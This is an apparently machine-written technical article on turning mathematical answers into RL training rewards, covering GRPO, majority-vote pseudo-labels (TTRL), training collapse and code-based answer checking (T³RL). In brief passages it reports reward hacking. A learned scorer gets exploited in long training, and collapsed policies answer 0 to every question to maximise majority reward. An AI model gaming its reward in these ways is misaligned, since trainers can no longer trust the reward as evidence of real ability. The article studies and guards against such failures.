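# Checking Language-Model Answers by Running Code When Building Training Rewards for Mathematics

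## How mathematical answers become training rewards

In reinforcement learning for language models, the model generates several solutions to a problem, a scoring rule gives each solution a number (the reward), and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring solutions more probable. Mathematics suits this method because most exercises and competition problems end in a number or a short expression, which a computer can compare with an answer key. By September 2026, *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) had described this kind of training as the dominant method for improving mathematical reasoning in models that have already learned to produce text.

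Many problems come without an answer key, and writing keys by hand is slow and expensive. A common substitute is a vote, in which the training program samples many solutions and treats the most frequent final answer as correct. This works badly when the model often makes the same mistake, because the mistake wins the vote and training makes it more frequent. One remedy is to write a short program for each candidate answer, run it, and let the result influence the vote.

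### Rewards from an answer key

The policy is the model being trained. A rollout is one complete solution sampled from the policy, including both the reasoning and the final answer. A reference answer is a known correct answer supplied with the problem.

The reward is simple to compute when a problem has a reference answer. The training program samples several rollouts for the problem, extracts the final answer from each and compares it with the reference. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, gave this scheme its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and applied it to about 15,000 problems from two standard collections, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems).

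DeepSeek-R1-Zero showed how much a model can improve with such a simple reward. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, rewarded it on mathematics only for a matching final answer and for following a prescribed layout. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult high-school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The team avoided using a second neural network to score the reasoning because, in their experience, a model trained for a long time finds outputs that such a network scores highly for the wrong reasons, a problem known as reward hacking.

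The drawback of a final-answer reward is that it gives no information about the reasoning. A rollout that reaches the right number through two errors that cancel earns the same 1 as a sound derivation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that whether this counts as a mistake in the reward depends on what its designer meant to reward.

Comparing an answer with the key is not trivial, because the same quantity can be written in different forms. The reward function in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) takes the answer that follows the reasoning, parses it into a standard form and looks for an exact match with the key. If that fails, it calls a slower routine that tests mathematical equivalence. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured three widely used programs of this sort. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but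 on average they accepted only 86% of the correct answers. The correct answers they rejected were often the same quantity in another form, such as 90° where the key had 0.5π. A reward based on an answer key therefore errs mostly by withholding credit from correct answers.

Many papers call the comparison program a "verifier". "Answer matcher" is less ambiguous, because in methods that run code, "verifier" refers to a larger system that works without an answer key.

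### From rewards to an update: GRPO

A reward of 1 does not settle how strongly the optimiser should reinforce a rollout. If the policy solves a problem almost every time, one more correct solution carries little information; if it nearly always fails, a single success carries a lot. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, handles this by scoring each rollout against the others sampled for the same problem. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the average reward of the group instead and saves the memory and computation. (*DeepSeekMath* itself took the rewards from a learned scoring model; Guo and colleagues later combined GRPO with answer matching.)

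The score of a rollout relative to its group is its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the rollout receives the same advantage. Training raises the probability of those tokens if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. A clipping rule limits how much one update can gain from changing any token's probability, and most versions also penalise large differences between the policy and an earlier copy of it.

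Take the question of how many positive divisors 60 has. The correct answer is 12. Someone who forgets to count 1 and 60 themselves gets 10. Suppose the policy produces eight rollouts, of which five end in 12 and three in 10, and the key contains 12. The rewards are five 1s and three 0s. Their mean is 5/8 = 0.625, and their standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375) ≈ 0.484. Each correct rollout therefore gets (1 − 0.625) / 0.484 ≈ +0.77, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.625) / 0.484 ≈ −1.29. The eight advantages sum to zero, so the three wrong rollouts share among them as much downward pressure as the five correct ones share upward. (Software that divides by 7 instead of 8 when computing the standard deviation gives +0.72 and −1.21, with the same signs and the same proportions.)

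Now turn the example round. Five rollouts end in 10, three end in 12, and there is no key, so the training program rewards whichever answer is most frequent. That rule is the majority vote, and it goes by that name even when the winning answer has less than half of the rollouts. The formula is the same as before and so are the numbers, but they land on the wrong rollouts:

| Rollouts | Final answer | Reward with a key | Advantage with a key | Reward by majority vote | Advantage by majority vote |
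|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 (wrong) | 0 | −0.77 | 1 | +0.77 |
| 3 | 12 (correct) | 1 | +1.29 | 0 | −1.29 |

Training now suppresses the three correct rollouts most strongly, whereas a key would have reinforced them most strongly. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that with 0/1 rewards, ignoring clipping and the drift penalty, the GRPO update on one problem equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards multiplied by a direction. The direction points from the average unrewarded rollout towards the average rewarded one. For a group of G rollouts with k rewarded, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k)) / G, which for G = 8 is the same at k = 5 as at k = 3. Replacing the key with the mistaken vote therefore moves the policy away from the correct answer by a step of the same length as the key's step towards it.

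The same expression is awkward for voting because it is largest when a group splits evenly. A 5–3 vote yields 97% of the maximum, and a 7–1 vote about 66%. Other things being equal, a close vote that two rollouts could have reversed therefore changes the policy more than a lopsided one.

When every rollout in a group earns the same reward, the standard deviation is zero and GRPO makes no update from that group. Bay and Yearick estimate that this would happen to 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of some 215,000 problems with measured solve rates. With an answer key, problems that are far too hard produce no update because all eight rollouts fail and earn 0. With a majority vote, these problems can still change the policy. If all eight rollouts are wrong and the most common answer appears three times, those three rollouts earn 1 and the policy moves towards that error.

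### Training on the model's own vote

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds a full training method on this rule. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning. The model trains on the questions of the same benchmark that is later used to evaluate it, without the training program having access to the answers. For each benchmark, the procedure runs as follows.

1. For every question, the policy generates 64 rollouts. Sampling is random, so the rollouts differ.
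2. A program extracts the final answer from each rollout and counts how often each answer occurs.
3. The most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label, an answer that training treats as correct although nobody has confirmed it.
4. Each rollout earns 1 if its answer equals the pseudo-label and 0 if it does not.
5. The program keeps 32 of the 64 rollouts, which saves computation, and GRPO updates the policy on them.
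6. The cycle starts again with fresh rollouts from the updated policy, and therefore with a fresh vote. Zuo and colleagues went through MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 10 times, and through the much smaller AIME 2024 set 80 times.

At the end, the researchers sampled new solutions to the same questions and graded them against the real answers, which they had not used until then. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with seven billion parameters, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024.

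That figure measures how well a model can adapt to a particular set of questions, so it is not comparable with the score of a model that has not trained on them. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge this overlap between training and test questions. To estimate an upper limit, they trained the same model on MATH-500 with the true answers, a run they label "RL (leakage)", and the curve for TTRL came close to that run's. Accuracy also rose when they trained on one benchmark and tested on others, so adaptation to the particular questions cannot fully explain the gains.

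The sixth step carries the most risk. Each vote uses rollouts from a policy that earlier votes have shaped, so a majority tends to grow whether it is right or wrong. A wrong answer that wins the vote is called a false-popular answer. In the divisor example, one update makes 10 more likely and 12 less likely, and the next eight rollouts will probably favour 10 more heavily. How often this happens depends on the model and the difficulty of the questions. Correcting it requires evidence from outside the loop, because every quantity inside the loop comes from the policy.

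### Solving with code and checking with code

For mathematics, an obvious outside source is an interpreter, a program that executes code in a language such as Python. Researchers first used interpreters to produce answers. In *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) and *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022), a language model writes its solution as a program, and the program's output is taken as the answer. Leaving the arithmetic to the interpreter raised Codex's accuracy on GSM8K from 65.6% to 72.0%. Later systems, such as the one in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), use reinforcement learning to train models that call tools while solving problems.

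A check program is code written to test an answer that the policy has already given. Suppose the policy reasons in prose that 60 has 10 divisors. The check program goes through the numbers from 1 to 60, counts those that divide 60 and prints 12. Since 12 is not 10, the rollout fails. The same code could be used to solve the problem, but then 12 would become the answer, and the policy would need the interpreter again for the next problem. In checking, the output is only compared with the answer the policy reached by itself, and the rest of the system receives only the verdict. The policy still has to learn to get to 12 without the tool.

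Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter*, observed that programs written to solve a problem often crash or return a wrong result, and that earlier methods had no way to catch these failures. They therefore prompted GPT-4, in a version that could run code, to solve the problem and then verify its answer with more code. The verification ended in "true", "false" or "uncertain", and when they sampled several solutions, they weighted each answer's vote by that outcome. They used the vote only to choose which answer to return and did no training.

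*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) moved the weighted vote into the TTRL loop, in a system called T³RL. As in TTRL, the policy first generates rollouts for a question, and a program extracts their final answers. A language model, either a separate one or the policy itself, then reads the problem together with one rollout and writes a program to check it. An interpreter runs this program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no harm, and a comparison of the output with the rollout's answer decides whether the rollout passes. The verifier consists of the model that writes the code, the interpreter and the comparison. In the vote, a rollout that failed counts once and a rollout that passed counts several times, and the answer with the largest total becomes the pseudo-label. Each rollout earns 1 if it ends in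 this answer and 0 otherwise, whether or not it passed its check. GRPO converts these rewards into advantages and updates the policy, which then generates the rollouts for the next pass.

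## When a majority vote is a good enough label

Checking answers with code takes a lot of compute. With 64 rollouts per question, the verifier has to write and run 64 programs for every question on every pass through the data. Whether the check is worth that compute depends on how much the model improves when trained on the majority vote alone.

### What training on the vote achieves

Majority-vote labels often work well in mathematics. Zuo and colleagues applied TTRL, which rewards agreement with the policy's own majority answer, to a dozen models. For four of them, the table shows the percentage of individual sampled solutions that were correct before and after training. AMC is a high-school competition easier than AIME, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

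| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

The method does little for a model that can hardly solve the questions before training. Four of the dozen models started below 2% on AIME 2024, and none of the four gained more than 2.5 points. Gains are also smaller on harder questions within a single benchmark. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500, accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest level and by 17 on the hardest.

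Such training teaches the policy to give in one attempt the answer it would have reached by voting, and it also makes the vote itself more accurate. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) notes that the majority accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, with 64 samples, rose from 66.4% to 85.2% under TTRL. After training, a single rollout was correct more often than the vote of 64 had been at the start. The policy therefore learned to solve problems on which its own vote had been wrong, most plausibly from training on those where the vote was right.

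Zuo and colleagues attribute part of the success to the model's wrong answers differing from one another. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote was correct on only 37% of the AIME 2024 problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards matched those an answer key would have given. A wrong rollout should earn 0, and it does whenever its answer differs from the pseudo-label, even if the pseudo-label is also wrong. Since the most frequent answer accounted for only 16.6% of the rollouts, most wrong rollouts differed from the pseudo-label and correctly earned 0.

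The 92% makes the vote look better than it is. Suppose that of 64 rollouts, 10 share one wrong answer, 3 have the correct answer and 51 have various other wrong answers. The vote then assigns the correct reward to 51 of the 64, or 80%. But only the 10 that share an answer have a positive advantage, so training suppresses the 3 correct rollouts along with the other 51.

### How a wrong majority takes over

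Liao and colleagues, who added the code check to TTRL, found that the share of majority answers that are wrong "rises sharply with difficulty". Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote was wrong on about a third of MATH-500 and on 63% of the harder AIME 2024. Wilson and colleagues' results for a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Base, imply the same pattern within MATH-500. Its vote was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems and on roughly one in six of the others.

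Sampling more rollouts helps keep training from reinforcing a popular wrong answer only when that answer won the vote through an unlucky sample. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this case, in which the policy favours the correct answer, from one in which the policy's most probable answer is wrong. They call the error from unlucky samples finite-rollout variation, and prove that for questions with two possible answers it shrinks exponentially as the number of rollouts grows. The error from a mistaken policy, which they call population-majority bias, does not shrink.

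Adding rollouts makes a majority vote more accurate if the policy usually gives the correct answer, and less accurate if it usually gives the same wrong one. When there are two possible answers and the policy gives the correct one with probability 0.6, a vote of 9 rollouts is right 73% of the time and a vote of 65 about 95%. If the probability is 0.4, the vote of 9 is right 27% of the time and the vote of 65 only about 5%.

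For the same reason, a large majority is no evidence that the label is correct. Wang and colleagues followed a small general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, as it trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Nearly all its pseudo-labels were wrong from the start, but the share of rollouts agreeing with the majority still climbed towards 100% while accuracy fell to zero. TTRL collapsed in 3 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark they tested, and two of these were on AIME 2025 with models whose initial accuracy was below 1%. Wang and colleagues' method, which makes smaller updates when the vote is split, avoided the third collapse but not the other two. It was designed to deal with unlucky samples, and these two models had almost no correct answers to sample.

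In longer training runs, the model may stop responding to the question. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for agreeing with the majority of its 32 rollouts and tested it on competitions outside the training data. After training on 12,000 MATH problems, or on 919 old AIME problems, it did about as well as a copy trained with reference answers. On DAPO, a demanding collection of some 17,000 competition problems, its accuracy matched the copy's at first, peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the copy kept improving. The majority reward jumped just as accuracy fell. By then the model was producing near-random text followed by almost the same final answer for every problem. Accuracy also collapsed when the model trained on MATH for more than two passes.

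Under a majority-vote reward, a policy that gives the same answer to every question earns the maximum, because its answers always match the majority. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows two rollouts from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions, when the model had reached this state. In one, the model correctly works out that a solution needs 68.4 g of sucrose, then gives 0 as its final answer. In the other, it derives the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answers 0. All the rollouts in each group answered 0, so they all earned full reward.

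The model could evidently still do the science, so this differs from a false-popular answer, where the policy is wrong about a particular problem. Of the Qwen and Llama models that Rahman and colleagues trained this way, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had already been trained on a lot of mathematics, kept its gains.

### Why wrong labels can cancel out

These failures make TTRL's successes harder to explain. On AIME 2024, most of the labels were wrong at first, yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy tripled. Wilson and colleagues argue that the number of wrong labels matters less than whether their effects on the model accumulate.

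In a training step, each problem in the batch yields a proposed change to every parameter, and the optimiser applies the sum of these changes. Because all problems use the same parameters, the change in the model's output on any one problem comes mostly from the others. Wilson and colleagues estimate that with 64 to 128 problems in a batch, a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of that change. A wrong label therefore has little influence even on its own problem. They examined 76 problems with a wrong majority from the first batch of their main run and estimate that the update based on votes still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

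To compare a batch's labels as a whole, they score the same rollouts twice, once by majority vote and once with reference answers, and compute the update that each scoring would produce. They then split the vote's update into two parts:

vote update = (1 − β) × reference update + sideways part

The number β is the shrinkage, the fraction of the reference update that the vote fails to deliver. The sideways part is perpendicular to the reference update, and its length divided by the length of the reference update is the misdirection, R. Shrinkage acts roughly like a lower learning rate, so it slows training without turning it. Only misdirection changes where the model goes. The cosine of the angle between the two updates is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed:

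cosine = (1 − β) / √((1 − β)² + R²)

At the start of the main run, β was −0.055 (the vote moved the model slightly further in the right direction than the reference answers did) and R was 0.43. The cosine was therefore 0.93, an angle of about 22 degrees, which narrowed to 14 degrees after 20 steps.

Misdirection stays small because of the way vectors add. The sum of 100 vectors of equal length is 100 times as long as one of them if they all point the same way, but only about 10 times as long if their directions are unrelated. Correct labels on different problems tend to push the model in a common direction, towards better mathematics in general, whereas a wrong label usually pushes it towards a mistake specific to one problem. In a large batch, the common direction therefore outweighs the errors, even if many labels are wrong. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this begins at around 40 or 50 problems. If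 the errors also share a direction, they grow as fast as the signal, and a larger batch does not reduce them relative to it.

Wilson and colleagues tested this on five models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, three from the Qwen family and two from Llama. Even two updates based on reference answers differ if they come from different problems, so the researchers divided each model's problems into halves and compared across them. Two reference updates had a cosine of between 0.37 and 0.84, depending on the model. When they replaced one of the two with a vote update, the cosine changed by less than 0.02 on four models and fell from 0.44 to 0.40 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After a correction for the noise of sampling particular problems, the estimates for all five models lay between 0.997 and 1.013. (Estimation error can push the figure slightly above 1.)

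An instructive experiment deliberately corrupts correct rewards. It uses rollouts from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and flips the same share of rewards either at random or by a rule. The rule takes the reward away from the longest correct solutions and gives one to the shortest incorrect ones, which favours short solutions on every problem.

| Share of rewards flipped | Cosine with the reference update, random flips | Cosine with the reference update, flips by length |
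|---|---|---|
| about 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| about 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| about 31% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

If each reward flips at random with probability ε, the average update is (1 − 2ε) times the reference update, so at 30% it keeps the same direction but has 40% of the length. With the length rule, the update has lost most of its alignment with the reference when 20% of rewards are wrong, and at 31% it points slightly away from the correct direction. Majority vote resembles random flipping. On the same rollouts, 7.5% of its rewards were wrong, and its update had a cosine of 0.997 with the reference update.

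This comparison does not justify training on votes in general, because it covers only problems on which some rollouts were correct and others wrong. On all other problems, the reference update is zero and has no direction. Yet a vote can still move the policy when every rollout is wrong. When Wilson and colleagues included all 256 problems of a batch instead of the 164 mixed ones, the estimated direction hardly changed, but misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75. If a question set were far too hard for the model, every rollout would be wrong on most of its problems.

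The training evidence is also thin. It comes from runs of at most 26 steps on one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and Qwen models are known to improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. Within those runs, training on majority votes did correct some wrong majorities. Of the 66 hard MATH-500 problems with a wrong majority, 13 had a correct one after 20 steps, about three times as many as resampling alone would explain. The run's training set included none of the 66, apart from a few near-duplicates.

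Training with reference answers still gave better results. On the whole of MATH-500, majority accuracy with 64 samples rose from 0.747 to 0.772 with vote labels and to 0.845 with reference answers. The difference was much smaller for single-rollout accuracy, which rose 23.7 points with vote labels and 26.2 with reference answers. Doubling the batch did not close the gap, so misdirection within each step cannot fully explain it. Part of the gap may arise because the errors of different steps are slightly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.03. Over the nine steps compared, these errors accumulated a little faster than unrelated errors would.

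### Where wrong labels do lasting damage

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Earlier researchers had trained models on labels that were supposedly all wrong and lost only about five points of accuracy. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of those labels and found 8 correct. In some cases the problem had several valid answers and the key listed only one, and in others the comparison program had failed to recognise an equivalent expression. They filtered the data with GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker and manual inspection, removing 16.4% of it and keeping 12,769 problems whose labels really were wrong. The wrong labels were Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own answers.

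Zhu and Kang then trained the same model on these labels for three passes. It finished behind a copy trained on clean labels by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC. A copy rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box did at least as well as the model trained on the wrong labels. They found no safe level of wrong labels. The loss was 1.5 points with 10% of the labels wrong and grew steadily as that share rose. With 50% wrong, five modified training algorithms, some of them designed to tolerate noise, finished 3.1 to 7.3 points behind ordinary GRPO on clean data. The model earned on average 149% more reward from the wrong labels than from the clean ones, because it already tended to give those wrong answers.

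Human errors had a similar effect in a related task, translating questions into database queries. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 training examples from a standard dataset, and models trained on the corrected version scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher.

The two papers mostly study different noise. The cancellation argument depends on correct labels to supply a common direction, and the all-wrong experiment has no correct labels. Its labels also never change, so each pass pushes the model towards the same mistake on the same problem, but in TTRL every vote comes from the current policy. When Wilson and colleagues relabelled rollouts from step 20 with the untrained model's majority answers, the labels were almost as accurate as fresh ones (33% correct against 35%) but delivered only 63% of the reference update, compared with 98% for fresh labels. They expect trouble when training returns to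 the same problems until the errors accumulate.

Zhu and Kang also tried random labels, such as an arbitrary whole number from 1 to 1,000, and the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it had started. This is also consistent with the finding that random flips were harmless. Flipping 30% of the rewards leaves 70% of them correct, whereas using an arbitrary number as the label denies the reward to almost every correct rollout and rewards an occasional guess that happens to match the number.

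The two papers agree more about final accuracy than their titles suggest, since both find that clean labels win by several points. They differ on what can be inferred about a whole run from a single update. The evidence so far favours the view that the agreement between updates holds for individual steps but doesn't guarantee where hundreds of them will lead. This way of reconciling the papers is an inference, because neither group ran the other's experiment.

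A third set of results, from Rahman and colleagues, fits less neatly. They replaced correct labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, which is close to Zhu and Kang's design. Most of their models stayed near their clean-data accuracy with up to 30% of labels corrupted, and Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science even at 70%. Llama models deteriorated once half the labels were wrong. The Qwen result may be too favourable, because Rahman and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if their comparison program rejected it, and a frequent answer that such a program rejects is sometimes the correct one in an unfamiliar form. The difference between the model families is harder to dismiss, and it agrees with their finding that only the mathematics-specialised model coped with majority rewards.

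### Which set-ups need an outside check

Checking answers by running code is most justified when a general-purpose model trains many times on a small, hard set of questions. Thirty AIME problems are too few for the errors to cancel reliably, the majority vote is wrong on most of them, and the same mistakes recur on every pass. Wang and colleagues planned 240 passes over AIME 2025 for the runs that collapsed. TTRL's large gain on AIME 2024 shows that repeated training on a small, hard set can succeed, but the model already had extensive mathematical training.

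A majority vote is probably a good enough label for a short run when a mathematics-specialised model sees thousands of varied problems once or twice and the labels come from its current votes. Running code to check answers can then close at most part of the remaining gap between training on votes and training on reference answers. The case for relying on the vote is weaker if the labels come from an older copy of the model or if training is planned to last many hundreds of steps.

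Most projects fall somewhere in between, and for them it is worth getting reference answers for about a hundred problems from the same source, first to measure how often the untrained model's majority answer is wrong. None of the studies establishes a threshold, but voting worked well on MATH-500, where a third of the majority answers were wrong, and became unreliable on AIME, where well over half were wrong. The wrong majority answers also need to be read. Unrelated mistakes may cancel out, but if many answers share the same kind of mistake, such as misreading "at most" or omitting the endpoints of a range, the errors will reinforce one another and a check is worth building even at a low error rate.

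The same problems should stay out of training and serve as a test during the run. Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small labelled set like this to decide when to stop. Training should stop when agreement among rollouts rises while accuracy stays flat or falls, a pattern that cannot be detected from agreement alone. With no reference answers at all, one can still count how often the same final answer wins on unrelated problems. That would expose a model that answers 0 to everything, but it would miss a wrong answer that wins the vote on only one problem. Catching those errors requires evidence from outside the vote.

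## Writing and running a program that tests an answer

A check program supplies evidence from outside the vote, but only about the conditions it tests, and it can easily leave one out. In an old puzzle, the task is to find the smallest positive integer that leaves remainders 2, 3 and 2 when divided by 3, 5 and 7. The answer is 23, but adding 3 × 5 × 7 = 105 gives 128, which leaves the same remainders. A program that tests only the remainders would therefore accept 128, even though it isn't the smallest such number.

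### Choosing what to test

The simplest check substitutes the rollout's answer into the conditions of the problem:

```python
n = 128  # the rollout's answer
print(n % 3 == 2 and n % 5 == 3 and n % 7 == 2)
```

This prints `True` for 128, just as it does for 23, because nothing in the program corresponds to the word "smallest". An enumeration tries every positive integer in turn and stops at the first that fits:

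```python
n = 1
while not (n % 3 == 2 and n % 5 == 3 and n % 7 == 2):
    n += 1
print(n)
```

The program prints 23, so a rollout ending in 128 fails. The rollout's answer does not appear in the program and is compared with the output afterwards.

Substitution works well when any value that meets the conditions is a correct answer, as with an equation that has one solution. It takes little compute, and the program can be written without knowing how to solve the equation. It is weak on problems that ask for the smallest value, the largest value or all values, and it is no use for most counting problems. For example, if a rollout answers that 60 has 10 divisors, there is no equation to substitute the 10 into.

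Enumeration works only when the range is small enough to search. If the three divisors were nine-digit primes, the answer could have more than 20 digits, and the loop would take too long to reach it. A program can instead recompute the answer by a direct method. SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, has a function for this kind of remainder problem, and in the original example it returns 23 without a search. The risk is that whoever writes the program may choose the wrong method.

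A program can also re-run the solution's own arithmetic. The traditional solution to the puzzle uses the numbers 70, 21 and 15. Each leaves remainder 1 on division by one of the three divisors and is a multiple of the other two. The sum 2 × 70 + 3 × 21 + 2 × 15 = 233 therefore has the required remainders, and subtracting 105 twice gives 23. If a rollout subtracts 105 only once, it gets 128, and a program that repeats its steps gets 128 too. Such a check would catch a slip in the addition, such as 223 for 233, but it doesn't test whether the solution uses the right steps.

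The last option is a constraint solver such as Z3, which takes a list of conditions and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that there are none, though on hard problems it may do neither. To test 128, one can ask Z3 for a positive integer below 128 with the same three remainders. Z3 finds 23, so 128 fails. If one lowers the limit to 23, Z3 proves that no smaller positive integer fits.

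| Check | What the program does | Verdict on 23 | Verdict on 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | tests the three remainders of the answer | pass | pass |
| Re-run arithmetic | repeats the rollout's own calculation | pass | pass |
| Enumeration | finds the first integer that fits | pass | fail |
| Recomputation | applies a remainder formula to the problem | pass | fail |
| Solver | tests the remainders and looks for a smaller integer that fits | pass | fail |

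Liao and colleagues used Z3 in an experiment outside mathematics, on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In one puzzle, A says that B is a knave, and B says that A and B are of different kinds. If "true" stands for a knight, the first statement becomes the constraint A = not B, and the second becomes B = (A xor B), where "xor" means that exactly one of the two is true. Z3 finds that A = false, B = true satisfies both constraints, so this answer is possible. Showing that it is the only answer requires a second query that excludes this assignment, which would have no solution here.

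### Instructing the model that writes the check

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues let the model choose how to check its answer. They gave GPT-4 Code Interpreter a one-sentence, zero-shot prompt (one with no worked examples) to solve the problem step by step using the interpreter, ending "please verify your answer using code interpreter". If the verdict was "true", the model gave its answer. If it was "false", the model revised the solution and usually verified again. If the model found no effective way to check, the verdict was "uncertain" and it gave the answer it had.

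To test whether the code mattered, they also asked the model to verify its answers in words. The table gives the percentage of problems solved across the whole MATH collection and in four of its seven subjects.

| Verification | All of MATH | Intermediate algebra | Number theory | Geometry | Prealgebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.69 | 50.1 | 77.2 | 53.4 | 86.3 |
| In words | 69.29 | 52.6 | 79.9 | 50.8 | 83.1 |
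| With code | 73.54 | 56.6 | 85.6 | 54.0 | 86.5 |

Verification in words did not raise overall accuracy, and lowered it in four of the seven subjects. Verification with code raised accuracy in all seven, most in number theory, where the conditions of a problem often translate into a line or two of Python. Geometry hardly improved, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to its reliance on diagrams. The model could use the interpreter to solve problems in all three set-ups, so access to code does not explain the difference. The 3.85-point gain from verification with code includes the effect of revisions made after a verdict of "false", so it does not measure how often the verdicts were right.

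Liao and colleagues wanted a more uniform check for training, so in T³RL the model that writes the program has to follow a few rules. It must not assume that the rollout's reasoning is correct. It should preferably recompute the answer from the problem statement, but may use the reasoning as a hint about which method to try. The program must be a single block of Python that computes the final result and prints nothing else.

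The first two rules exist because a model that has just read a fluent solution tends to translate it into code, including its mistakes. Liao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. In the remainder puzzle, code that translates the faulty solution faithfully prints 128, whereas code that recomputes the answer prints 23.

The hint helps because a small coding model may not find a workable method by itself, and the rollout often contains one even if its arithmetic is wrong. But using the hint means the check is not fully independent of the solution it is checking.

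The rules about printing exist because the program's output is later compared with the rollout's answer. If a program printed "The answer is 23", its output would not equal 23. The ban on hard-coded values is meant to stop the model from copying the rollout's answer into a print statement, which would always produce a match.

These rules exclude plain substitution, because a rollout whose program prints `True` instead of 23 would fail. In effect, the model has to solve the problem again in code. The paper argues that mathematical answers suit this method because they are hard to find but easy to verify, and recomputing them gives up part of that advantage. However, the check no longer depends on the model listing every condition that a correct answer must meet, which is where the substitution check for 128 went wrong.

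The paper is inconsistent about which check T³RL performs. It describes the verifier as turning the rollout's reasoning into a program, which is closer to re-running the solution's arithmetic, but the prompt asks for recomputation, though only as a preference. The programs were therefore probably a mixture of both, so the reported results cannot be credited to either kind.

### Running the program

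During training, the interpreter executes thousands of programs that nobody has read. A faulty one might overwrite files, fill the memory or try to open a network connection, so each should run in a sandbox with a memory cap and no access to the network or the training system's files. The programs must also be unable to read any reference answers kept for evaluation.

Liao and colleagues allow four libraries, `math`, `numpy`, `fractions` and `sympy`. The last two matter most for checking because they can work with exact fractions and roots where ordinary Python arithmetic rounds. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments on MATH, GPT-4 was free to use other packages but still used SymPy most, about 2.6 times as often as `math`, which came second. Listing the allowed libraries in a prompt doesn't prevent a program from importing others, so the sandbox has to enforce the list.

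Every program also needs a time limit. The enumeration above stops after 23 steps, but if the model mistakenly writes `n % 3 == 3`, no integer meets the condition and the loop runs forever. Running a program took about 49 milliseconds on average in T³RL, so a limit of a few seconds would rarely interrupt a working program.

A program that crashes or runs out of time has not tested the answer. Liao and colleagues saw many such failures when they tried a checking model with only 0.5 billion parameters. Its programs lacked import statements, had malformed code blocks or ran on into endless comments. One used a variable, `a_minus_3d`, that it had never defined. These mistakes are in the check and would have occurred whether the rollout's answer was right or wrong, so the result is a missing verdict rather than a rejection.

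T³RL sets a flag v to 1 if the program's output equals the rollout's answer and to 0 otherwise. A program that outputs an error message therefore also gets v = 0, so the flag does not distinguish a check that gave no verdict from one that found a mismatch.

| What happened | Evidence about the answer | T³RL's flag |
|---|---|---|
| The output matches the answer | in favour | 1 |
| The output is a different answer | against | 0 |
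| Crash, timeout or no output | none | 0 |

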